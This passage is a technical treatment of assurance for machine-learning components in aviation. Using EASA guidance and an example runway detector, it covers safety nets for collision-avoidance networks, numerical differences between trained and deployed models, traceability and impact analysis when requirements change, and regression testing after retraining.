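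Researchers can use physical quantities as inputs again by connecting an image generator to the network. In a competition benchmark for a taxiing aircraft, the combined network takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. Nine tools settled all 60 instances. These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

Unlike the other image requirements, RWY-6 can be tested exhaustively. It requires "no runway" whenever every pixel has the same value, so a single value describes the whole image. A greyscale camera with 256 brightness levels has only 256 such images. A colour camera with 256 levels in each of three channels has 16.8 million, which would take 19 days to test at ten images a second. T10 is not exhaustive because it tries only all-black and all-white images.

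### Safety nets

If a table of right answers exists, engineers can correct a network's errors as well as find them. They can build a smaller table, called a safety net, that stores the right answer wherever the network is wrong or they have not shown it to be right. At run time, a check module searches the safety net first and uses the network's output only if it finds no entry.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trace the safety-net idea to a 2021 design for ACAS Xu by Damour and others. The 2021 team divided a reduced input space, with both aircraft's speeds fixed, into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. Any box without a proof went into the safety net, so the aircraft could use the network only in boxes where agreement had been proved.

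Christensen and colleagues replaced these proofs with testing at every point of a grid. They used two simplified, openly available systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents (the VerticalCAS of the coverage study). They trained the networks on every grid point, with no separate test set, because they wanted to compress a finite table rather than to generalise from a sample. They then compared the networks with the table at every point and stored the disagreements in the safety net.

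| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share of points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a workstation processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

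ACAS X needs at least 4 GiB of memory if it uses only tables, but a current flight management computer has 512 MB. The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point however poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the safety net larger.

The guarantee has limits, however. The system rounds each real encounter to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. HCAS has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, so if they are evenly spaced over the full circle, rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5°. The 2021 design did not have this gap because its proofs covered continuous regions. Agreement with the table also does not show that the table's advice is safe. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and a real system would be much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of a full ACAS Xu table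 would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 for each HCAS network.

Christensen and colleagues argue that exhaustive comparison with the table satisfies EASA's objectives for requirements-based verification, LM-10 and IMP-11, without a separate verification campaign. Their argument is convincing for LM-10, which concerns the trained model. For IMP-11, EASA expects tests on the target hardware, so a comparison on a workstation is not enough. Repeating the comparison on the target hardware is feasible, though. Checking all 36.5 million VCAS points would take about 28 minutes at the workstation's speed, or about two days on a processor a hundred times slower.

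The repeat is also necessary because two pieces of advice can have almost equal scores. A tiny numerical difference on the aircraft's processor could then make the network give wrong advice at a point where it was right on the workstation, and the safety net would have no entry to correct it.

### From the trained model to the inference model

EASA divides the process of putting a trained model on an aircraft into three steps. Conversion removes parts of the model that are needed only for training, turns the weights into constants and may change the file format. Optimisation adapts the model to the target processor, for example by changing the number format or using a method that needs fewer multiplications. Engineers then build the software or hardware that runs the model, using established standards such as DO-178C. EASA notes that graphics processors still need specific guidance, partly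 because their timing can be hard to predict.

Applicants must record the tools, hardware and assumptions behind each conversion and optimisation. They also set tolerances for how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's, and must show that the transformations preserve the model's required properties. If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour or performance, EASA wants engineers to return it to the learning process and verify its effect there.

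Reducing precision is a common optimisation. Training typically uses 32-bit numbers with about seven significant digits. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers takes a quarter of the memory, but allows only 256 possible values. If these are spread evenly from −1 to 1, rounding can change a weight by up to 0.004.

Outputs can differ even at the same precision, because computers round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting before adding gives 1. Two processors that add the same products in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs. For this reason, the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the performance of the trained model and of its executable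 equivalent as separate items of evidence.

### A small difference near a threshold

Suppose the runway detector calculates a confidence score for each image and reports corners only if the score is at least 0.5. The tolerance for the score is 0.001. In this example, the scores for both images are within the tolerance, but each image's result changes from a pass to a failure.

| Image | Trained model | Inference model | Effect |
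|---|---|---|---|
| Runway in view, corners correct | Score 0.5004, reports corners | Score 0.4997, reports "no runway" | The approach now fails RWY-3 |
| Runway hidden by haze, calculated corners 15 pixels off | Score 0.4996, reports "no runway" | Score 0.5003, reports corners | The approach now fails RWY-1 |

Such cases may not be rare. The 2,995 approaches for RWY-1 contain about 2.6 million images. If 1 image in 100,000 has a score within 0.001 of the threshold, the output could flip on about 26 images, and the test allows no failures. Engineers can use the trained model's scores to list these images in advance and check what would happen if the output flipped on each one. They still have to run the whole test data set on the inference model, as EASA requires, and give the results to the safety assessors.

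Corner positions are easier to handle because they have no threshold of their own. If the trained model's error is at most 7.5 pixels and the conversion moves each corner by at most 0.5 pixels, the inference model stays within the 8-pixel limit. Label errors add to this total, so with labels accurate to 1 pixel, the trained model's measured error would have to be at most 6.5 pixels.

A tolerance measured on test images may not hold for other images. In principle, a verifier could compare the two models over a whole region of inputs. Katz and colleagues analysed two copies of a network side by side to prove that small input changes had little effect for any input. This doubled the number of neurons, and they succeeded only with small networks. The specification format introduced in the 2026 competition can describe properties that involve several networks, so such comparisons are easier to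 set up, but the format doesn't make them easier to solve.

### Proofs and rounding errors

Rounding also weakens proofs, because most verifiers analyse an ideal network that calculates exactly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounds on the exact output may not hold for the deployed network's output. They built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks.

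Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a malicious supplier could. Smaller discrepancies matter mainly when a property holds only narrowly, so engineers can allow for them by proving the property with a margin. If rounding can change each ACAS Xu score by at most e, they should prove that the right advice's score is better than every other score by more than 2e, since its score could rise by e while another falls by e. They then have to justify e for the target processor. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for the deployed network are much harder to compute than those for the ideal one.

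The competition's organisers faced the same difficulty when checking counterexamples, which they run in a fixed software environment. If a counterexample's output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still receives full points, but the organisers do not use the result to overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline results could change in a different environment.

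### Target hardware and real sensors

EASA's first test environment for the integrated constituent is the target hardware, where engineers can run the stored test images through the same software as in flight, including the steps before the network. Suppose one of those steps reduces each image from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels wide, and the flight version places pixel centres half a pixel away, in the reduced image, from where the training version did. This shifts the corners by 2 pixels in the original image, a quarter of the limit in RWY-1, even if the network is unchanged.

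The hardware also has to be fast enough. RWY-5 requires ten images a second, so a detector that handles one image at a time has 100 milliseconds for each. Even if the average is 60 milliseconds, a few images might take 150, so engineers need to establish the worst-case time with the processor's other tasks running.

Applicants must also assess how differences between the training platform and the verification platform could affect the model. EASA waives this analysis for applicants who verify all the model's properties on the target hardware. Using the target hardware is safer for the runway detector, although a later change of processor would mean repeating the verification.

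In EASA's second environment, the constituent is connected to the camera and the rest of its subsystem. Testing there can reveal problems that don't show up with stored images, such as dropped images or incorrect exposure. If the images' timestamps are 0.1 seconds late, the aircraft will have moved about 6 metres at 120 knots, and the monitor will compare positions from different moments. Engineers can also disconnect the camera to see what the detector receives. If the equipment keeps repeating the last good image instead of sending a black frame, RWY-6 doesn't apply, and the developers need a new requirement for frozen images.

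Instead of flying all 2,995 approaches again with the finished equipment, the testers could fly a smaller number, save the images and replay them in the first environment. If the outputs match those from the live flights, this supports applying the stored-image results to the live system, as long as the stored images came from the same type of camera. Some of these flights should be at dusk and in rain, when exposure problems are most likely.

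### Closing requirements at each stage

Engineers close a requirement when they have all the evidence they need for it. Checking requirements early is useful because faults are cheaper to fix before integration, but most of the runway detector's requirements have to stay open until later.

| Requirement | Trained model | Constituent on target hardware | Constituent connected to the camera and subsystem |
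|---|---|---|---|
| Learning process, such as the choice of loss function | Close by reviewing the training records | – | – |
| Tolerances between trained and inference models | Record reference outputs | Close by comparing outputs | – |
| RWY-1 and RWY-3, limits on failures | Estimate failure rates | Run the full test data set | Close once live and replayed results match |
| RWY-2, form of the output | Preliminary check | Close | – |
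| RWY-4, "outside ODD" report | – | Test with simulated times and weather reports | Close with the real clock and report connections |
| RWY-5, image size and rate | – | Measure worst-case time | Close with the real camera |
| RWY-6, uniform images | Preliminary check | Close by testing every uniform image | Check what a failed camera sends |

Proposed Issue 03, which EASA has not yet adopted, would largely keep the same division. According to Christensen and colleagues, it retains LM-10 almost word for word as SU-LM-11 and covers IMP-11 in SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07.

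The limit of 1 misleading approach in 100,000 does not appear in the table because it applies to the whole landing display. Engineers can verify that the display meets this limit only after integrating the detector with the position software and the monitor.

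## Updating test cases when requirements change

Engineers have to reopen a closed requirement when they change its wording, the conditions it covers or the data behind its tests. If they don't, no test failure will alert them, because the old tests keep passing even though they check a requirement that no longer applies.

Impact analysis is the search for every requirement, data item, test case and result that a change affects. According to *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), the general safety standard IEC 61508 and the automotive standard ISO 26262 require it. The paper also reports that nearly 65% of practitioners consider managing requirement changes a significant challenge.

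No trace links connect a requirement to particular weights in a trained model, so impact analysis for an ML constituent has to follow links through the data.

### The links that a change follows

| Item | Example from the landing display | Needs links to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | Misleading guidance on at most 1 in 100,000 approaches | RWY-1, and the assumption that the monitor misses 1% of errors |
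| Model requirement | RWY-1 | Its test cases, their sample size and the label accuracy requirement |
| ODD parameter | Light: day or dusk | The matching OD parameter, RWY-4 and every image taken in those conditions |
| DQR | Labels within 5 pixels | RWY-1, the labelling instructions and the labels |
| Data item | An image from a dusk approach in rain | Its source flight, recorded conditions, label version and data set |
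| Test case | T3 | RWY-1, the images it uses and its pass criterion |
| Result | No failures in T3 | The versions of the test case, data, model and hardware |

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to list and verify all of an item's ancestors and descendants. With these links, engineers who discover a faulty camera can find every result that relied on its images. They can also start from a strange result and find the images and labels it relied on. Model cards and dataset cards, the summary sheets that many developers publish, describe each item separately, without these links.

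Links to individual images are often the weakest. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) finds that existing record-keeping systems leave gaps at the level of single data samples. For the landing display, light and weather can be recorded once per approach, but distance and label version can differ from image to image.

Test results also need a link to the exact model tested. Developers often keep the same name for a model after they reduce its precision or convert it for another processor, so they can mistakenly record a result for the trained model under the inference model. *Atlas* (2025) describes a system that creates an authenticated record each time someone transforms a model, which would distinguish the trained model from the inference model.

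Each link should include version numbers, so that "T3 version 1 tests RWY-1 version 1" is visibly out of date once RWY-1 reaches version 2. Calculated numbers need links to every input to the calculation. For example, RWY-1's limit of 1 in 1,000 depends on both the monitor and the system's limit.

Common requirements tools such as IBM DOORS and Jama Connect keep requirements and links in one place, but they do not automatically create the detailed links needed to trace a change into models stored in other tools. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* proposes "executable" links, which contain enough information for software to open the items at both ends. With such a link from the light parameter to the image records, software could find every dusk image.

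### Impact analysis in six steps

1. Record the old and new wording, the reason for the change and who approved it.
2. Follow the links in both directions and mark every linked item as out of date.
3. Review each marked item, then keep, revise or retire it and record why. If an item changes, mark the items linked to it as well.
4. Look for requirements without tests and tests without requirements.
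5. Rerun every test whose input, pass criterion or model has changed.
6. Give the results and any new derived requirements to the safety assessors.

Under the rule in step 3, the search stops at any item that a reviewer finds can stay as it is. Without this rule, even a small change to RWY-1 would reopen nearly the whole project, because RWY-1 links to thousands of images and those images link to most of the tests. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for component updates. If an update preserves the component's agreed interface, engineers may only need to reassess that component, but a change to the boundary between components can invalidate several later claims. There are no principled rules yet for telling these cases apart, so reviewers have to rely on judgement.

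Software can help reviewers find the parts of a safety case affected by a change, but it also flags parts that aren't affected. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes two methods that use trace links for this. One works only with a particular template for ML components, and the other needs people to remove the false alarms.

Developers can also prepare for changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method in which they mark the claims in a safety case whose evidence is provisional or needs monitoring, and estimate how much effort new evidence would take. After a change, the analysis starts from those claims. For the landing display, a manager who proposes a tighter failure limit would then know that the evidence for RWY-1 took seven weeks of flying.

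In step 4, testers should label the adversarial robustness tests that have no parent requirement, so that nobody deletes them by accident. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) uses a comparable two-way check for farm machinery. Developers add test scenarios until they cover the whole ODD, then compare the two and correct whichever is wrong.

Impact analysis can only find requirements that someone wrote down. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) followed a public-sector text-classification project for 15 months and reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, of which the team had formalised only 40%. Most had emerged from experiments, model outputs and integration after modelling began. An aviation project would have stricter records, but its developers also learn a great deal during training. If an engineer discards overexposed images because they cause detection errors,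 that decision is effectively a requirement on the data, and later impact analysis will miss it unless the engineer records it.

### Three changes to the runway detector

The following changes are illustrative and independent of each other. Each starts from the original requirements, with the ODD limited to day and dusk.

| Test | Safety limit ten times tighter | Night added to the ODD | Labels accurate to 2 pixels |
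|---|---|---|---|
| T1–T3, corner errors | More approaches | Add night approaches | New limits on the measured error |
| T4, shifted images | Keep | Add night images | Keep |
| T5, form of the output | Run on the added images | Run on the added images | Keep |
| T6, missed runways | Keep | Add night approaches and a new contrast threshold | Keep |
| T7, "outside ODD" required | Keep | Remove the night case | Keep |
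| T8, "outside ODD" forbidden | Keep | Add the night case | Keep |
| T9, image rate | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| T10, uniform images | Keep | Keep after review | Keep |

### A tighter safety limit

Suppose the safety assessors lower the limit on misleading guidance from 1 in 100,000 approaches to 1 in a million, because many more aircraft will carry the display than they first expected. If the monitor still misses 1% of the detector's errors, the detector's new limit is

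(1 in 1,000,000) / (1 in 100) = 1 in 10,000

After the developers revise RWY-1, its zero-failure test grows from 2,995 to 29,956 approaches. If the model is unchanged and passed the original test, those 2,995 approaches still count, so the testers need 26,961 more. T4 does not change because its tolerance depends on the 8-pixel limit, not the failure rate.

The testers also need many more runways. If approaches to the same runway have the 5% correlation assumed earlier, and the testers use ten approaches per runway, they would need about 43,440 approaches to 4,344 runways. With fewer than 1,498 runways, no number of approaches would be enough.

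A detector that comfortably met the old limit may not meet the new one. If it fails on 1 in 10,000 approaches, it had a 74% chance of passing the old test but has only a 5% chance of passing the new one, so the developers will probably have to improve it. The assessors could instead leave RWY-1 unchanged and require a monitor that misses only 0.1% of errors, but confirming that figure by testing would require the monitor to catch 2,995 detector errors in a row.

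The change also affects the labels, although the label accuracy requirement does not include a failure rate. If 1 approach in 10,000 contains a badly misplaced label, the chance that the test set includes at least one such approach rises from 26% with the old set to 95% with the new one. The developers therefore need to limit how often labels may break the 5-pixel bound, and they will only think of this if the DQR is linked to RWY-1.

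They may also want to tighten the separate limit of 1 failure in 100 approaches for each condition. They chose that figure by judgement, so no calculation connects it to the system's limit. Someone would think to reconsider it only if the reason for the choice had been recorded.

If the link from the system's limit to RWY-1 is missing, the detector still passes all its tests and the tests still cover every requirement. Pilots could then see misleading guidance ten times as often as the new limit allows. If someone updates RWY-1 but it isn't linked to the sample size, the testers may run 2,995 approaches again. A detector that fails on 1 in 2,000 approaches, five times the new limit, would pass that test 22% of the time.

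Whether further testing is worthwhile also depends on why the requirement changed. If the assessors tightened the limit because they now consider misleading guidance hazardous, the detector moves to level B, which EASA does not accept, and further testing would be wasted.

### Adding night to the ODD

The display's OD already includes night, but the detector's ODD does not. Adding night as a third level of light increases the number of full combinations from 288 to

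4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 432

and the number of pairs of values from 105 to 119. The 14 new pairs combine night with the four distances, three offsets, three visibility levels, two surfaces and two kinds of precipitation. Without the impossible combination of rain and a dry runway, the totals are 324 combinations and 118 pairs.

Three night approaches can cover all 14 new pairs:

- left of the centreline, visibility over 10 km, dry runway, no rain
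- on the centreline, visibility 5–10 km, wet runway, rain
- right of the centreline, visibility 3–5 km, wet runway, no rain

To test the three new pairs against the limit of 1 failure in 100, the testers would fly 299 approaches for each, or 897 in all. Covering every full combination at night takes at least 27 approaches.

The older pairs need attention as well. Rain on a wet runway still counts as covered, but all the evidence for it comes from day and dusk. The overall failure rate changes too. The detector in the earlier example errs on 0.95 in 1,000 approaches by day and at dusk. If a fifth of all approaches will now take place at night, it can err on at most 1.2 in 1,000 of them:

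0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1 in 1,000

RWY-4 requires the report "outside ODD" from the end of dusk until dawn, so the developers have to delete that condition. In T7, the constituent passed if it gave this report one minute after the end of dusk. Giving the report then is now a failure, and the testers move the case to T8. The old night test only set a clock, so they also need labelled night images to check that the detector finds the runway. They keep T10 unchanged because "no runway" is the right output for an all-black image, which a working camera can produce at night and a failed camera can produce at any time.

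EASA asks reviewers to keep the OD, the ODD and the functional requirements consistent, and the landing display shows why. Suppose the developers add night to the ODD table but have not linked the light parameter to RWY-4. They write new tests for the detector, which passes because it finds the runway at night. They also rerun T7, which passes because the constituent still adds "outside ODD" to its output. The pilots have no guidance at night even though every test passes.

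Other requirements change their meaning without changing their wording. RWY-3 applies when the runway is "in view", which the developers defined by a contrast threshold that they set with pilots' help for haze. At night, pilots recognise a runway by its lights, so the developers need a new experiment to define "in view". Labellers also need to know whether to mark the lights or the edge of the pavement. If the lights stand 2 metres outside the pavement, marking the wrong one shifts a corner by about 8 pixels at half a nautical mile, which is the entire limit in RWY-1.

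### Removing a condition

Narrowing the ODD gives the detector less to do, but the tests still have to change. If the developers remove rain from the original ODD, the expected result of every rain test changes to "outside ODD", and RWY-4 needs a way to recognise rain, such as the airport's weather report.

The number of possible pairs drops from 104 to 91. Of the nine approaches that covered all pairs, three took place in rain. When the testers remove them, five pairs that have nothing to do with rain lose their only test:

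- left of the centreline and visibility over 10 km
- left of the centreline and dusk
- visibility over 10 km and dusk
- on the centreline and visibility 5–10 km
- right of the centreline and visibility 3–5 km

Flying the same three approaches without rain restores the coverage. The failure-rate test also shrinks. If a fifth of its 2,995 approaches were flown in rain, 2,396 remain. With no failures, these show only that the detector fails on at most 1 in 800 approaches, so the testers have to fly 599 more in dry weather to support RWY-1 again. If the images have no record of the weather, the testers cannot tell which approaches to remove.

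When developers remove a condition from the operational design domain (ODD), an assessor should ask why. EASA allows developers to limit the ODD to conditions in which the model performs well enough. But if a detector fails four times on a test set, always in rain, and the developers then exclude rain, no failures remain in that test set. The developers have used the test results to choose the ODD, much as they might have used them to choose a model, so they need new test data to confirm the choice.

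### More accurate labels

The label accuracy of 5 pixels was too loose for an 8-pixel limit, so the developers now require every label in the test data set to lie within 2 pixels of the true corner.

| Measured error | Labels within 5 pixels | Labels within 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Certain pass | At most 3 pixels | At most 6 pixels |
| Undecided | More than 3 and up to 13 pixels | More than 6 and up to 10 pixels |
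| Certain failure | More than 13 pixels | More than 10 pixels |

If the testers relabel the images before raising the limit from 3 pixels to 6, they will re-measure some corners unnecessarily, but if they raise the limit first, they could pass a corner that is 11 pixels from its true position. A set that contains both old and new labels needs a separate limit for each, so every label must have a version number.

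Changing the test labels does not change the detector's outputs, so testers who have saved the outputs can compare them with the new labels without running the model again. The limit for the trained model, which has to leave room for the half-pixel shift that conversion may cause, also changes from 2.5 to 5.5 pixels.

Teams can easily overlook that label accuracy depends on the runway surveys. At half a nautical mile, 5 pixels correspond to about 1.2 metres and 2 pixels to about 0.5 metres. If a survey is wrong by 1.2 metres, labels calculated from it can be 5 pixels off even if the team carefully recalculates them. The records would then wrongly list the labels as accurate to 2 pixels, and testers would use the 6-pixel limit with labels too inaccurate to justify it.

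*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on 19 interviews with staff from six companies and four research organisations that work on automated driving. Interviewees described labelling rules that changed mid-project, often without updated instructions, and teams that had to send finished batches back for correction. One said, "We couldn't trace which annotation version caused which issue." The same interviewee reported that version conflicts had destroyed 15% of a project's labels for three-dimensional scans. The interviews cannot show how common such losses are, but they support recording which version of the rules each batch followed, a precaution that takes little effort and that this interviewee also recommended.

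*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) offers forms for this purpose. One form records the system goal that the labels serve, who owns the labelling instructions, how that person numbers new versions and how labellers learn of changes. Another describes individual rules for standard cases, edge cases and exceptions. The forms build on an earlier template for data requirements, with fields for related requirements, the system-level goal, evidence and acceptance criteria. For the landing display, these fields would hold the links to the surveys and to RWY-1. Peng and colleagues have so far tried the forms on one automotive case and compared them with 18 known types of labelling error, so nobody has shown that they reduce errors in a full project.

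### EASA's four kinds of change

EASA's *Concept Paper* has a table for applicants who want to change an approved ML constituent. For each of four kinds of change, the table lists which learning assurance objectives apply again and which the applicant can satisfy with records from the earlier project.

| Kind of change | Example | Work that applies again | Work that earlier records can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
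| Installation | A function approved for one airport moves to another | ODD boundaries, data collection and labelling, most of the learning process, implementation and verification | DQRs, architecture, validation of requirements, derived requirements |
| Application | A model that detects aircraft now has to detect drones | Practically everything | Practically nothing |
| Development environment | The developers adopt a newer version of their training software | Learning process, implementation and verification | ODD, DQRs and data |
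| Inference platform | The model moves to a new processor | Architecture, derived requirements, implementation and verification of the inference model | ODD, DQRs, data, and training and verification of the trained model |

Requirements capture applies to all four, as do the three objectives for confirming that the work is complete: DM-08 for the data, LM-16 for the trained model and IMP-12 for the constituent.

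Of the landing display's changes, only adding night conditions fits the table. It resembles a new installation because the function stays the same and its domain changes. For the tighter safety limit and more accurate labels, applicants can start from another objective, RU-01, which is to assess the impact of reusing a model, including whether it performs well enough for the new requirements.

EASA's entry for data quality requirements (DQRs) under a new installation is "No change in DQRs", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. EASA counts data set completeness and representativeness among the DQRs, and both depend on the operational design domain (ODD), which a new installation changes. Werner and colleagues likewise expect the ODD's parameters and ranges to determine the DQRs.

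A DQR can keep its wording when the ODD changes if it refers to the ODD only in general terms. For example, "The images cover every level of every ODD parameter" still applies after the developers add night to the ODD, though EASA does ask them to collect and verify new data. A DQR that lists day and dusk by name has to change, and so does a labelling rule that does not mention lights. Even a move between airports can require a new rule. If the new runway has a stretch of pavement before its landing threshold, labellers must know whether to mark the start of the pavement or the threshold.

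Two other entries for a new installation are doubtful for the same reason. EASA expects no validation of requirements, yet that step includes the consistency review that would catch the conflict between the new ODD and RWY-4. It also expects no derived requirements, although it lists defining the ODD among the activities that produce them. DM-08 would probably reveal missing night images, since it includes reassessing the ODD and how well the test data cover it. But developers usually finish that step late, when collecting more data is expensive. Applicants should therefore review the DQRs, the functional requirements and possible derived requirements whenever the ODD changes, which takes little effort if nothing needs to change.

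EASA treats an increase in assurance level separately. If a safety assessment moves a constituent from level D to level C, the applicant identifies the additional objectives, reuses existing records where they are good enough, and may fill the gaps by reverse engineering. Reverse engineering is a reasonable way to supply a missing description of the model's architecture, but not a missing requirement or expected result, because the model will always pass a test based on what it already does.

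### Keeping matching versions together

Configuration management means recording which versions of different items belong together and controlling how they change. EASA applies it to all of an ML constituent's life-cycle data, explicitly including the collected data, the training, validation and test data sets, and the tools that transform the data. Developers should also apply it to test cases, pass criteria, labelling instructions and trace links.

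A baseline is a set of approved versions. After the label change, the landing display's new baseline would contain the 2-pixel labels, the 6-pixel limit and the same model as before. The test software should block tests that combine the 6-pixel limit with the old labels. The developers also have to keep the old baseline, because aircraft in service may use a model that passed under it, and engineers investigating a problem will need to repeat the original tests.

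The ODD needs version control too. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes an ODD for automated driving written in a language that Apple developed for configuration files. A program can then check that values are within their permitted ranges and that developers have set every parameter that has no default. In the example, lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and developers must specify whether traffic drives on the left or right. Skoglund and colleagues want each change to the ODD to include a reason, an approval and an impact analysis. They demonstrate the format but do not test whether it prevents mistakes.

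With an ODD in this form and recorded conditions for each image, software could list the 14 uncovered pairs as soon as someone adds night. It could also calculate when the expected result of T7 and T8 should be "outside ODD". But if the constituent takes its limits from the same file and someone enters the minimum visibility as 2 km instead of 3 km, the constituent and its tests would both use the wrong number, and the tests would not detect the error. A person still has to compare the file with the approved requirements.

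*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) suggests limiting how far changes spread by fixing the high-level requirements, so that separately developed subsystems remain compatible, and letting each subsystem's own requirements change. The landing display's label change would then affect only the detector's subsystem, but the tighter safety limit would extend beyond it because it affects how the allowance for errors is divided between the detector and the monitor. The paper also adds feedback from operations to EASA's W-shaped process.

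### Predicting the effects of a change

*World Requirement Model* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for predicting which items in a project a change will affect, even where a direct link is missing. The model represents the project as a network of items, such as requirements, constraints, components and tests, with ten types of link between them. It reads the text and links, then ranks the existing items by how likely they are to be affected.

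He and colleagues built 282 artificial cases in six domains and compared models on 28 of them. They used mean average precision, which is 1 if a model always ranks every affected item above every unaffected one. Their model scored 0.724, compared with 0.623 for a simpler one that read each item's text but ignored the links. The simpler model did better in eight of the 28 cases. They also used these 28 cases to choose which version of their model to evaluate, so the scores may be too high. The correct answers were also generated, rather than taken from changes in real projects.

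A more basic problem is the way the model calculates its ranking. The score for each item is effectively

score = (a part that depends on the item and its links) + (a part that depends on the change)

The part of the score that represents the change is the same for every item, so it raises or lowers all the scores together and does not change their order. He and colleagues acknowledge this. For the landing display, the model would rank the tests in the same order whether the developers added night or improved the labels, even though adding night reverses the expected result in T7 and improving the labels does not affect it. The network can also hold only 48 items, far fewer than the images in a test set. Such a ranking might help engineers notice items that deserve more links, but they still have to work out themselves which tests a particular change affects.

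## What evidence remains valid after retraining

If the landing display's developers add images of wet runways at dusk to the training data and retrain the detector, the requirements, the ODD and the test cases stay the same, but the weights change. All the earlier test results came from the old model, which the aircraft will no longer carry.

### Choosing which tests to rerun

In regression testing, engineers rerun tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. With ordinary software, they can often skip some tests because they can trace which code each test runs. If the altitude alert's programmer changes the 300-foot limit, the tests at −1,001 and 50,001 feet don't need to be rerun, because the program handles invalid readings in a separate branch that doesn't use the limit. The other seven tests must be rerun.

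Selecting tests by code dependence selects every test for a retrained network, because all images pass through the same weights. Extra training on wet runways at dusk could change a runway detector's output for a dry runway at noon. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) points out that selection by code dependence is safe by construction. Nobody has such a guarantee for a retrained module, so testers can only measure how many regressions a selection method misses.

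One study examined simulated robots that carry out a task in four phases, such as reaching and grasping, with a separate learned module for each phase. After replacing a module, testers can either repeat the whole task or test the new module alone, which takes much less effort. In 48 replacements on a task where two arms insert a peg into a hole, testing the module alone gave the right verdict 36 times. Repeating the whole task was also right only 36 times, partly because that test allowed a small drop in success and the reference verdict did not. A combined method, which repeated the whole task only when the module test was inconclusive, was right 39 times with half the effort of always repeating the whole task.

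Nine wrong verdicts out of 48 are too many to rely on when approving an aircraft update, but tests that take less effort than the full test are still a good way to reject poor candidates before running it.

### New failures behind a better average

Suppose the old and new detectors both run on the same 10,000 approaches, and the number with a missed runway falls from 100 to 70. Both detectors meet RWY-3, which allows 500. These totals don't show how many of the 70 failures are new. Retraining could have fixed 30 failures and caused none, fixed all 100 and caused 70 new ones, or had a result in between. Pilots could therefore lose the display at an airport where it had always worked.

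A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. When failures are rare, most of the new model's failures will be negative flips unless the two models are similar. If the two detectors' failures were unrelated, about 69 of the new detector's 70 failures would be negative flips. Testers need both detectors' results for each approach to count them.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a new image classifier makes errors that the old one did not. The old model had learned 500 kinds of object, and a larger new model learned those and 500 more. On images of the original 500 kinds, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images went from right to wrong. Another 9.37% must therefore have gone from wrong to right, so the new model introduced about two errors for every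 three it removed.

Retraining only part of a network does not prevent new errors either. In another of their experiments, they retrained only the final layer while increasing the number of classes from 50 to 100, and 7.08% of the images went from being classified correctly to being classified incorrectly.

Language models can also fail after an update on problems they previously solved, even when their average accuracy rises. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed on 10 to 17 of those.

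None of these rates applies directly to a runway detector, which has a different task and far fewer errors. But the language-model results suggest that retesting only the cases where the old model was unsure could miss changes. The old model's confidence was a fairly good guide to which multiple-choice answers would flip, but on the programming problems it was often no better than guessing.

### Training methods that reduce regressions

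Developers can make negative flips less likely through distillation, training the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. Ricci and colleagues combined this with a bonus added to the new classes' scores during training and removed afterwards. The bonus makes the new classes easier to recognise, so the network has to learn to separate the old classes more clearly. Their model also imitates a second model, trained normally on all the classes, so that it still learns the new classes well.

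| Training method | Error on the original classes | Images newly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 22.32% | 6.14% |
| Imitating the old model, mainly where it was right | 21.78% | 5.21% |
| Imitating eight new models and the old one | 20.42% | 4.27% |
| Ricci and colleagues' method | 19.84% | 3.49% |

Their method almost halved the new errors, but developers have to tune the size of the bonus for each data set. Ricci and colleagues trained every model from scratch, which they describe as the hardest case.

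*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two other approaches. One limits the number of negative flips, possibly to zero, but in practice replaces that limit with a penalty during training. The other keeps the old model running alongside the new one and chooses between their answers case by case.

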